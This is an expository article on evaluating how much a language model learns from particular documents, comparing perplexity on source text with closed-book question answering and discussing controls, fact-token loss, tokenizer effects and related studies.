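# Perplexity on source text and closed-book questions as tests of what a language model knows

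## Two ways to ask whether a model has learned a document

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it learns most of its facts from the documents it is trained on. Researchers commonly check how much it has learned from a particular document in two ways. Perplexity on the source text measures how well the model predicts the document's words. Closed-book questioning measures how often the model correctly answers questions about the document without access to the text.

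The first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* names the film and its director, Christopher Nolan. A later sentence, "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", leaves out the title, which is clear from context. There are two ways to test whether a model trained on this article has learned who edited the film. One gives the model the article through the word "by" and measures how much probability it puts on "Jennifer". The other asks, "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" without providing the article. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* to illustrate how differently a document presents a fact and a question asks for it.

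### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a separate program called the tokenizer. A common word is often one token, while a rare name may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeats this prediction at each position in a text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

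The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. For a document *d* with |*d*| tokens, the average loss is

$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t} \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

where $d_t$ is the token at position *t* and $d_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, $\exp(L_d)$.

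A short excerpt from the Oppenheimer sentence illustrates the arithmetic. The probabilities below are invented and represent a model that has not yet trained on the article. Each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability, given all the text before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| handled | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| by | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Jennifer | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Lame | 0.20 | 1.61 |

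The losses add up to 9.32, so the average is 1.86 and the perplexity is about 6.4. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely tokens at each step. If training on the article raises all five probabilities to 0.99, the perplexity falls to 1.01. A perplexity of exactly 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, get the same number by multiplying the five probabilities, taking the inverse, and then taking the fifth root. The root corrects for length. The probability of a text shrinks as the text gets longer, so without a correction a paragraph could not be compared with a page. Two models' perplexities are also not directly comparable if their tokenizers split the same text differently.

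The textbook presents perplexity as a test on text the model has never seen, where a low value is a sign of general skill at prediction. On source text from the training set, a low value may mean only that the model has learned that particular text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as a measure of a model's "surprise" and proves that it can be very low even on a sequence the model gets wrong.

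### What comes before the answer

A loss can also score an answer to a question. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, Jiang and colleagues use

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

This is the same calculation as before, but over fewer tokens and conditioned on different text. In $L_d$, the probability of "Jennifer" depends on the title, the director, the cast, the plot summary and finally the words "Editing was handled by", whereas in $L_a$ it depends only on the question "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?"

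Perplexity scores each token given the true preceding words of the document, whereas a closed-book question doesn't supply that preceding text. The question may share a word or two with the document, such as "handled" and "editing" here, but a user could just as well ask "Who edited Oppenheimer?"

A trained model could therefore give "Jennifer" a probability of 0.99 inside the article and 0.02 after the question. Each term in $L_d$ measures the model's prediction at one position in the document, given the text before it. The document doesn't begin with the question, so no term includes a prediction made after it. Driving every term to zero fixes the model's predictions after each opening stretch of the article, but its predictions after any other string depend on how far the training generalises. Some generalisation is likely because the same weights produce both predictions, but the formula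 doesn't guarantee it, and only a test can show how much occurs.

Because the title is missing, Jiang and colleagues argue, the model has to infer from context that "editing" means the editing of *Oppenheimer* in order to store the fact in a form it can use to answer the question. It may not need that link to predict the next word of the article, because a model that has memorised the sequence can continue it correctly whether or not it has connected Lame's name to the film.

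The two tests also differ in where the earlier tokens of the answer come from. When software computes perplexity, it gives the model the true text up to each position, even where the model's most probable word would have been wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. When a model answers a question, each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and nothing corrects a wrong one. If "Jennifer" has a probability of 0.02 after the question, the model will probably generate some other first name, and the surname will then follow from that wrong name.

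The answer loss $L_a$ is intermediate between the two tests, because the model's input contains the question instead of the document but still includes the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Jennifer" after the question, and 0.95 to "Lame" after "Jennifer" is supplied. The two losses are 3.91 and 0.05, which average 1.98. The loss on the second token is close to zero, although the model would rarely generate "Jennifer" by itself.

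Perplexity on the source text and closed-book accuracy can give very different results. Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on a set of film articles until its perplexity on them reached 1, but it answered only 27.6% of the closed-book questions correctly.

### Closed-book and with-document questions

In closed-book questioning, the model's prompt contains the question but not the source text, and the model cannot use a search tool. The prompt may also include a few unrelated questions with their answers, to show the format. The model answers by ordinary next-token prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". The most probable next token should be "Charles", and then "Darwin". Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

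With-document questioning, which many papers call the open-book setting, puts the source text into the prompt along with the same question. The model then only has to find the answer, which helps to separate a lack of knowledge from trouble with the question. Before any training on the film articles, Llama-2 7B answered 9.5% of Jiang and colleagues' questions closed-book and 72.2% with the article in the prompt. It evidently knew few of these facts but could find most of them in the article. On the other 27.8%, the model may have misread the text or given a correct answer in words that the scoring did not accept. Similar problems can occur closed-book, so a wrong closed-book answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact.

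"With document" can mean with only an excerpt. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of the nanochat family of small models, supplies about 200 words around the answer because the documents in its corpus are very long. This presumably makes the task easier than searching the full text, so with-document figures from different studies are not interchangeable.

Closed-book testing grew out of an earlier fill-in-the-blank test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and counted a model as knowing the fact if it predicted the missing word. They mainly tested BERT, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text. Perplexity is not well defined for models of that type, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* points out. Petroni and colleagues used ranks instead, and the model had to rank the right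 word first in a list of about 21,000. The larger BERT did so for 32.3% of facts, averaged over 41 kinds of relation. Some wordings worked better than others for a given relation, and Petroni and colleagues concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know. The same caution applies to any closed-book score, since the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

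They also tried something closer to a test on source text. For each fact in a sample, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that state it, blanked out the answer and had the models fill it in. Several of the models had trained on Wikipedia, so the test partly measured whether those models could reproduce sentences from their training data.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, replaced the blanks with real questions. They trained T5, another Google model, on question–answer pairs and then gave it new questions with no supporting text, withholding the documents that came with the datasets. They named the task "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students have to memorise the material beforehand. On the quiz questions of the TriviaQA dataset, the score rose from 29.1 for a model with 220 million parameters (weights) to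 50.1 for one with 11 billion.

Both studies tested a model's general knowledge, and neither checked whether a model could answer questions about a particular document it had been trained on. Roberts and colleagues did note that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any given fact.

The basic set-up has changed little since then. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of obscure facts on which sources differ, gives the model only the question, without sources, reference answers or tools.

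### Continued pretraining and instruction-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token over an enormous collection of text. Continued pretraining carries on the same procedure with new documents. It is the usual way to put a new document into a model's weights, and it minimises $L_d$. Perplexity on the source text directly measures how well the training has done this, so enough training should lower it. Closed-book accuracy has no such direct connection to the training.

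Instruction-tuning trains a model on questions or instructions paired with suitable responses. Jiang and colleagues compute the loss in this stage on the answer tokens only, so the training minimises $L_a$. The questions must be about documents other than those being tested, or the model could repeat answers it had already seen. In their experiments, the test questions are about 256 film articles, and the instruction-tuning questions come from 1,720 others.

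Models usually go through continued pretraining first and instruction-tuning afterwards. If the continued pretraining includes no question–answer pairs, a model may fail a question because it has lost the question-and-answer format, whether or not it has learned the fact. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-2 had trouble keeping to the format after several passes over raw documents, so they mixed in 64 question–answer pairs to prevent this.

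### Who is doing the measuring

Someone who has trained a model on a document wants to know whether the training worked. They have the weights, can compute perplexity exactly, and can ask the model the same questions before and after training. If the trained model answers incorrectly, they can rule out the possibility that the document was missing from its training data.

Perplexity can fall substantially while accuracy on questions stays near chance. This matters for a user who watches perplexity alone because it takes little compute to measure and nearly always improves. *MedLLM* (2026) describes continued pretraining of a 0.1-billion-parameter model on medical text. Perplexity fell from 27.3 at step 1,000 to 13.6 at step 25,000, yet accuracy on four-option medical questions reached only 27.9%, where guessing gives 25%. *MedLLM* treats this as direct evidence that the model learned the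 form of medical language without retrievable facts. The model does seem to have learned the form, but it is less certain that it failed to learn the facts. Perplexity was measured on validation text and the questions came from a separate benchmark, so some of the facts tested may never have appeared in the training documents. A cleaner test would take the questions from those documents.

Outside users often cannot access a model's weights, so they may be unable to compute perplexity. Closed-book answers are also hard to interpret if the developer has not disclosed the training data. A wrong answer could mean that the model was not trained on the document, and a right answer could come from other pages that state the same fact.

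In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison under these limits. They drew facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, and gave each model the original passage up to just before the answer. The model had to complete the statement or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They then asked about the same facts without the passage. Like perplexity, the first test uses the true preceding words, but the researchers graded what the model wrote, so they needed no access to probabilities. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this test for 95–98% of facts, but could not recall 25–33% of facts without the passage unless they reasoned before answering.

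When the training data are public, an outside examiner can search them for the answer to a question before asking the model. The nanochat models in *NanoKnow*, for example, were pretrained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus that anyone can search.

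## Choosing documents and controls

A correct answer shows that a model learned from a document only if the model could not have given that answer before training on it. The model may already have known the fact from another page, or it may have guessed because the question or the answer options left few plausible answers. Even with documents chosen to be new, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 answered 17.2% of Jiang and colleagues' film questions correctly before it had trained on the articles, so only the rise above that figure can count as learning from them.

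Researchers mostly use four kinds of document: text dated after the model's training cutoff, invented documents, biographies made from templates, and encyclopedia pages that the model has probably trained on.

### Text dated after the cutoff

Most developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A document written later cannot be in that data, and it is as untidy as other real prose. But its facts may be older than the document. Jiang and colleagues point out that information about a film released in 2023 could have been available earlier. The director and star of *Oppenheimer* were publicly known long before its premiere.

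A new page can also contain old facts. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) collects 12,290 facts from Wikipedia pages that editors created or greatly expanded between January 2022 and April 2025. One example is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The song came out in 2005, so a model could have learned this from many older sources.

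The remedy is to date the facts as well as the document. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of recent biomedical studies, dates each paper by its earliest appearance, including as a preprint, which ruled out 95 candidates. The eight models it tests have cutoffs from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5), so it includes only papers first made public after June 2026. Any such collection goes out of date as newer models appear.

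Another option is to use a model trained only on old text instead of choosing new documents. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on English text from before 1931, and tries to teach it 1,000 later facts, 100 per decade. Later text can still slip into a historical collection, so this needs checking. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for it with 2,344 dated events. Its historical models generally predict descriptions of events less well when the events come after their cutoffs, but the paper cautions that this doesn't rule out leakage.

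### Invented documents

If a document describes people and places that don't exist, the model can't have learned about them from any other page. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on invented creatures and on news from after the cutoff. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly answered 1.1% of the creature questions and 14.1% of the news questions. After training, it correctly answered 96.4% and 70.4%. The creature answers had to match the reference exactly, while a language model judged the news answers. This more lenient scoring may partly explain why the news score was higher before training.

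Those facts each appeared in about 200 or more separate texts. When an invented fact appeared in only one text, the same model answered 5.0% of the questions after training. Anyone who builds an invented corpus therefore has to decide how often to state each fact, and should report that frequency.

Invented text can also be unlike anything a model would normally train on. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used a language model to rewrite Wikipedia passages with new names and false details, and some of the stories involve interstellar travel.

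Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, used more realistic documents. They wrote 75 short news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events, with five four-option questions per item. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another item names the world's new fastest man, and a question lists Usain Bolt as a wrong answer. A model that hasn't learned the news will tend to choose Bolt, so its score can fall below the 25% expected from random guessing. Park and colleagues wrote almost everything by hand. When they tried generating questions with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, the questions often made no sense without the news or contained cues to the answer.

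The Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after being trained on it. Training worked much better on question–answer pairs that the model had generated with the news in view, and in mathematics and coding the larger models came close to their scores with the news in the prompt. This benefit almost disappeared when each training example stated the news before the question. Park and colleagues suggest that stating the news first made the answer easy to predict, which left the model little to learn from. An ordinary document that defines a term and then uses it may have the same effect.

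Later events can also contradict plausible fiction or make it true. In one item, Canada beats Brazil in the final of the 2026 World Cup, and a model trained since that summer may have learned the real result. Another item describes Donald Trump launching a meme cryptocurrency, which he did in January 2025.

A related method trains a model on text that contradicts what it learned earlier. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B draft encyclopedia pages from memory, then had a Gemini model replace the names, dates and numbers. In one rewritten page, the game *Resident Evil Village* comes from "Aetheris Studios" instead of Capcom. The model cannot produce that answer from prior knowledge. But training must displace the old answer as well as teach the new one, so scores on the 252 rewritten pages measure something harder than ordinary learning.

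For ordinary learning, Hou and colleagues built a second set of 776 pages. Some postdate the model's cutoff, while others are older passages whose accompanying questions the model had failed. Screening passages this way is easy, but a model can fail a question about a fact it has encoded, in which case later training may only make the fact easier to recall.

### Biographies and encyclopedia pages

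Templated biographies fill fixed sentences with attributes such as birthplace and employer. They let a researcher control each fact exactly, but their prose is formulaic and their facts are not always independent. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) chose names to suit each person's nationality, which makes the biographies more realistic but lets a model guess the nationality from the name.

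Encyclopedia pages are useful when researchers cannot train the model, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3. However, they cannot question the model as it was before it trained on the page.

Testers also can't be sure which version of the page the model learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) measured perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages to find the month each model predicted best. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of the same pages. FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best predicted versions from around January 2020, because other sites had copied the text. An answer that looks wrong against today's page may be correct for the version in the training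 data.

These pages are therefore useful for testing what a model can recall, but poorly suited to measuring how much it learned from a particular document. For that, invented text is the cleanest choice if the researcher can train the model, and the researcher can use post-cutoff text to check that the result holds for real prose.

### A fictional corpus in detail

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, set out to combine invented facts with the style of ordinary web pages. They used GPT-4o to generate the material in stages:

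1. It wrote 100 seed events, each a one-paragraph premise. The prompts supplied a year and some random words for variety, and ruled out science-fiction themes such as time travel.
2. It expanded each premise into an outline listing people, events, places, times and reasons.
3. From each outline it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. This gave 1,500 documents.
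4. It wrote five question–answer pairs for each document, or 7,500 in all. One asks where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place, and the answer is Lake Ypsilon.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then removed questions with identical wording and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036.

They trained Llama and Gemma base models on the documents but not on the questions. On average, 5% of the sequences in each training batch were fiction and 95% were ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the text verbatim without improving on related material at any point.

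To separate kinds of learning, the researchers divided the corpus in several ways:

| Split | Training text | Held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | All documents about two-thirds of the events | All documents about the other third |
| Document | Ten documents about every event | One document in each style about every event |
| Style | Four styles, for every event | The fifth style (news or blogs in the experiments) |
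| Outline | Outlines of two-thirds of the events | Outlines of the other third |

In the document and style splits, the held-out text uses different words to describe events that the model has trained on. In the event split, it describes events that are new to the model.

Loss on the training documents fell steadily, while loss on held-out documents fell at first and then rose as the models overfitted. For every model, the lowest held-out loss was lower in the document split than in the event split, as expected if knowing the event helps, but the difference was small.

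For verbatim completion, the models received the beginning of a document and had to generate its last 50 tokens exactly. They almost never succeeded before training, and they never learned to complete held-out documents. The strongest models eventually completed every document they had trained on. The later experiments stopped well before that point, at about 500 training steps.

The multiple-choice test gave each question four options and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Training on documents raised accuracy, more so for larger models. The document and style splits gave the largest gains, the event split a smaller one, and the outlines the smallest.

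The outline result is surprising because an outline states the facts most plainly. Training loss on the outlines fell almost to zero, so the model had memorised most of them, yet the loss on answers to questions did not consistently improve. A model can therefore predict a source text almost perfectly while very little transfers to questions. The cause is less clear because there were only 100 outlines against 1,500 documents, so the model trained on each outline many more times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate the effect of the list format from that of the small, uniform set.

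The event split produced a second surprise. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they scored questions about trained events and held-out events separately:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained events (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never encountered. The two gains differ by 0.5 points, and the sampling error on that difference is roughly 1.7 points with this many questions. This test therefore gives no clear sign that the model learned the particular facts in its training documents.

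The answer options explain some of this. The researchers took the wrong options from the answers to other questions, and many were poorly suited to the question. For example, one question about a held-out event was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon". The options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards. It could have chosen Bright without knowing about the event, because he was the only person listed. "Western and Eastern" was an option for almost a third of all questions, and over a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had first chosen that phrase.

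Overlap between the stories is another possible cause. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that their documents resemble one another more than they intended. But when they compared names and words in the trained and held-out material, they found no unusual overlap for the questions on which the model improved. They conclude that the model learned mainly general patterns of the fictional text. It may still have learned some facts, since a test with such weak wrong options could easily miss them.

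### Three controls

A measurement of learning from documents needs at least three comparisons.

**The model before training.** The model should be tested before training with the same questions, prompt and scoring, because its starting score can differ from the theoretical guessing rate. Llama 3.1 began at about 31% on the fictional questions, where random choice gives 25%. The starting score also affects how much the model can improve. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) taught a model eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 points where it had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 on the one library that started at 31.1%, even though the training loss fell normally. One library is weak evidence for a threshold, but the result is a reason to prefer documents the model knows little about.

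**A model trained on unrelated text** shows which changes come from the training procedure itself. It should be trained for the same number of steps and with the same settings, but on none of the documents. In the fiction experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on web text showed no gain in multiple-choice accuracy. Loss on real trivia answers rose similarly whether the model was trained on fiction or on web text alone, so the rise was not evidence of damage from the invented facts.

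A stricter control uses text that matches the documents in style but lacks their facts. *ContinuousBench* includes something close to this, since one of its methods for generating synthetic text imitated the corpus without conveying its content. Accuracy on questions about the invented creatures was 1.0% before training on that text and 0.2% after. Learning the style alone didn't improve accuracy, probably because the model had to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list.

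**Questions about held-out documents.** These should come from the same source and go through the same filters, and the model should never train on the documents behind them. If *A* stands for accuracy, the gain specific to the trained documents is

$$(A_{\text{trained, after}} - A_{\text{trained, before}}) - (A_{\text{held-out, after}} - A_{\text{held-out, before}})$$

For the fictional events this gives 13.4 − 12.9 = 0.5 points, where a simple before-and-after comparison would have reported 13.4.

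Real text can produce the same pattern. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested six models on questions about events later than their new training data. Five improved, and the average change across all six was 0.028 on a 0-to-1 scale, similar to the improvement on questions about the period the data covered. The paper presents this as evidence that the gains are more than memorised answers, but it also means those gains cannot be credited to facts in particular documents.

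The held-out documents must not repeat the facts in the trained ones, or the subtraction will remove real learning. The document split above would therefore fail as a control, but the event split is suitable. Random assignment guards against one set of questions being easier than the other. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each test passage to appear between 0 and 256 times during pretraining, and the passages assigned zero appearances serve as the held-out set. They also trained matching models without any of the inserted passages.

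## Measuring how well the text has been absorbed

After choosing documents and controls, the tester can measure how well the model predicts the text. This requires the model's token probabilities but doesn't require any questions yet.

### The scoring procedure

1. Before training, compute the loss of every token in the source text. Keep the individual losses as well as the average.
2. Train the model and score the same text again. If a document is too long for the model's input, split it in the same places both times, because the first tokens of each piece have little text before them.
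3. Score held-out documents from the same source before and after training.
4. Do the same for paraphrases of the trained documents.
5. In the trained documents and the paraphrases, average the loss over only the tokens that state facts.

The held-out documents and paraphrases help to explain a fall in loss on the source text:

| Source text | Paraphrases | Held-out documents | Likely explanation |
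|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Little change | Little change | The model learned the exact wording |
| Falls | Falls | Little change | The model learned something about the content that carries over to other wordings |
| Falls | Falls about as much | Falls about as much | The model adapted to the style or subject |

Real results usually mix these patterns. Each paraphrase needs its own baseline score from before training, because it may be easier or harder to predict than the original. It should also place the answer after the words that identify it, as in "The film's editor was Jennifer Lame." "Jennifer Lame edited the film" opens with the name, where even a reader who knew the fact could not predict it.

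Step 5 gives the answer-token loss, measured here inside the document. In the *Oppenheimer* article, the fact tokens are "Jennifer" and "Lame" where the name first appears. Later mentions are less useful because the model can copy the name from earlier in the text. The simplest way to find the fact tokens is to search the article for the questions' reference answers.

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, automate a similar step for whole fields of research. Their program picks out characteristic terms in scientific papers and tests whether a model can predict each one from the start of its sentence. One prompt about reinforcement learning ends with "the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay". They argue that ordinary perplexity also counts words that a model can predict without knowing the field. Because their targets are technical vocabulary,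 a good score shows familiarity with a field more than knowledge of any one document.

### How an average can hide the facts

A document's average perplexity can mislead a tester because it can be low even when the model predicts the facts poorly, since most tokens aren't part of anything a question would ask about. Suppose a 100-token passage has 94 tokens with a loss of 0.05 each and six fact tokens with a loss of 3.0 each. The total loss is 22.7, so the average is 0.227 and the document perplexity is about 1.25. On the six fact tokens alone, perplexity is about 20, and the model gives each correct token a probability of only about 5%.

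This dilution has a limit, because no token's loss can be negative. If the average loss over *N* tokens is $L_d$, the total is $L_d N$. The *k* fact tokens can account for at most all of it, so

$$L_{\text{fact}} \le \frac{L_d N}{k}$$

Equivalently, perplexity on the fact tokens is at most the document perplexity raised to the power *N*/*k*. For six fact tokens in 100, this gives:

| Document perplexity | Highest possible perplexity on the fact tokens |
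|---|---|
| 1.25 | 41 |
| 1.10 | 4.9 |
| 1.05 | 2.3 |
| 1.01 | 1.18 |

A model with a perplexity of 1.25 on the source text may have learned almost none of the facts, but a model with a perplexity of 1.01 must assign the fact tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 0.85.

Even with that average, the model could still get one token wrong. A model that always picks its most probable token can make a mistake only where the correct token has a probability of 0.5 or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. At a perplexity of 1.01, the total loss over 100 tokens is about 1.0, enough for one such token. At just under 1.05, the total is enough for all six fact tokens. Both values round to 1.0, so it is better to report perplexity to three decimal places or to report the average loss itself.

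A model whose perplexity on a document is close enough to 1 must be predicting the facts correctly within it, so dilution cannot explain why the model fails questions about them. Jiang and colleagues' Llama-2 reached a reported perplexity of 1 and still failed almost three-quarters of the questions. Dilution could explain these failures only if the 1 is rounded and most of the remaining loss fell on the facts.

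### Evidence from long documents

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found that perplexity was diluted when models had to use information from far back in a long prompt. In one test, the prompt lists many numbered registers and the model has to state the number in one of them. Perplexity on that number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the rest of the response, which mostly repeats the question, was almost unrelated to accuracy.

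Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues designed a metric, LongPPL, that selects key tokens automatically. A separate reference model computes each token's long-short difference:

$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{the last } K \text{ tokens})$$

They set *K* to 4,096. For a token to count as key, this difference must be above 2, meaning that the full text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. Its probability given the full text must also be above 0.135, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with all of it. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

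Across nine models, LongPPL on government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. For ordinary perplexity the correlation was −0.11. (It should be negative, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.)

The result is good evidence that an average over all tokens can hide a model's performance on the tokens that matter for a task. It does not show what facts the model has stored, because the information is in the prompt. The selection rule is also unsuitable for testing stored facts, since it favours tokens that the model can work out from earlier text. For example, it would tend to select a later mention of Jennifer Lame but not the first.

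Some practical findings about LongPPL carry over. When Fang and colleagues let the tested model choose its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished between the models, which is a reason to choose fact tokens from the reference answers and not from the tested model's losses. Scores based on very few tokens are also unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL was sometimes extreme. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), only 1.42% of tokens qualified as key, and the paper pools them across all documents before averaging. Pooling also makes sense for short source texts that state only a few facts each.

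### When perplexity favours the less accurate model

Veličković and colleagues prove their result for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies a very long string correctly and confidently, changing one bit gives a second string so similar to the first that the model's predictions barely change, so it copies the second string wrongly. The wrong bit has a high loss, but perplexity depends on the average loss over the whole string. As the strings get longer, the perplexity of the wrong copy approaches that of the correct one, which is close to 1 if the model is confident enough.

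This is consistent with the bound above. Facts make up a fixed 6% of the text in the dilution example, whereas the single bad token in the proof makes up an ever smaller share, so *N*/*k* grows and the bound becomes useless. A long document with a perplexity near 1 could likewise contain an isolated fact that the model has not learned, and that gap would show up in the individual token losses.

Veličković and colleagues also show how perplexity can rank two models in the wrong order. Take a yes-or-no task on which a model has accuracy *a* and always gives its chosen answer a probability of *c*. Then

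$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -a \log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with *c* = 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.88. A model that is right 80% of the time with *c* = 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, because each confident mistake raises perplexity so much. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore mean choosing the first, which is less accurate.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and tested it at many points during training. On new strings no longer than those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings eight times as long as the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy.

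Neither experiment involves stored facts. The wrong ranking is also unlikely on source text with a perplexity near 1, where the model must predict almost every token correctly. It could more easily affect the answer-token loss after a question, because a question looks different from the document the model trained on. After training, a model could answer more questions correctly yet have a higher average loss if it had become more confident in its remaining mistakes.

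### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A model tested before and after training splits the text into the same tokens both times. Two different models may not, and because perplexity depends on the average loss per token, the one that produces more tokens gets a lower perplexity for the same total loss. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy scored models on the same Wikipedia text, which came to 288,768 tokens for Llama 3 and 328,704 for Mixtral. Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10, apparently better than Gemma 3 27B's 4.74. When they recalculated both using Llama 3's token count, Mixtral's rose to 4.99 and Gemma's to 4.90, which put Gemma ahead.

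Bits per byte removes the need for a reference tokenizer. It converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L_d}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 20 nats on a 450-byte passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their perplexities are 1.22 and 1.17, but both get 0.064 bits per byte.

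Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although many papers say it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by considering untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such models have learned nothing, so a neutral metric would score them equally. But a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte and more bits to predict each token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning.

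Bits per byte can also mislead across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content may take more bytes in one script than in another. When several models train on the same document, comparing how far each one's score falls is therefore safer than comparing their final scores.

### Chat models and hidden probabilities

Perplexity is harder to interpret for chat models because the training that makes them assistants also changes the probabilities they assign to text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The chat versions had consistently higher perplexity across nine collections of text, even on chat data. The gap remained after the researchers trained both versions further on those collections.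 A chat model may therefore have high perplexity on a document because of this change, rather than because it failed to learn the document.

Testers can avoid the problem by scoring the base model, or reduce it by comparing the same chat model before and after it trains on the document. They can also use the rank of the correct token among the model's predictions, as Sharma and colleagues do, since rank depends only on the order of the predictions and not on the model's confidence in them. Using ranks may not fully solve the problem, because Li and colleagues report signs that chat models are also worse at ranking likely text.

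If a service returns only text, the tester can instead mask an answer in the passage, or cut the passage off just before the answer as Calderon and colleagues did, and grade what the model writes.

### Low perplexity on text the model never saw

Low perplexity on a document doesn't prove that the model trained on it, because some text is easy for almost any model to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* looked for passages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model could complete word for word, and many of those it found were software licences and other boilerplate. The fixed wording of templated biographies is also easy to predict.

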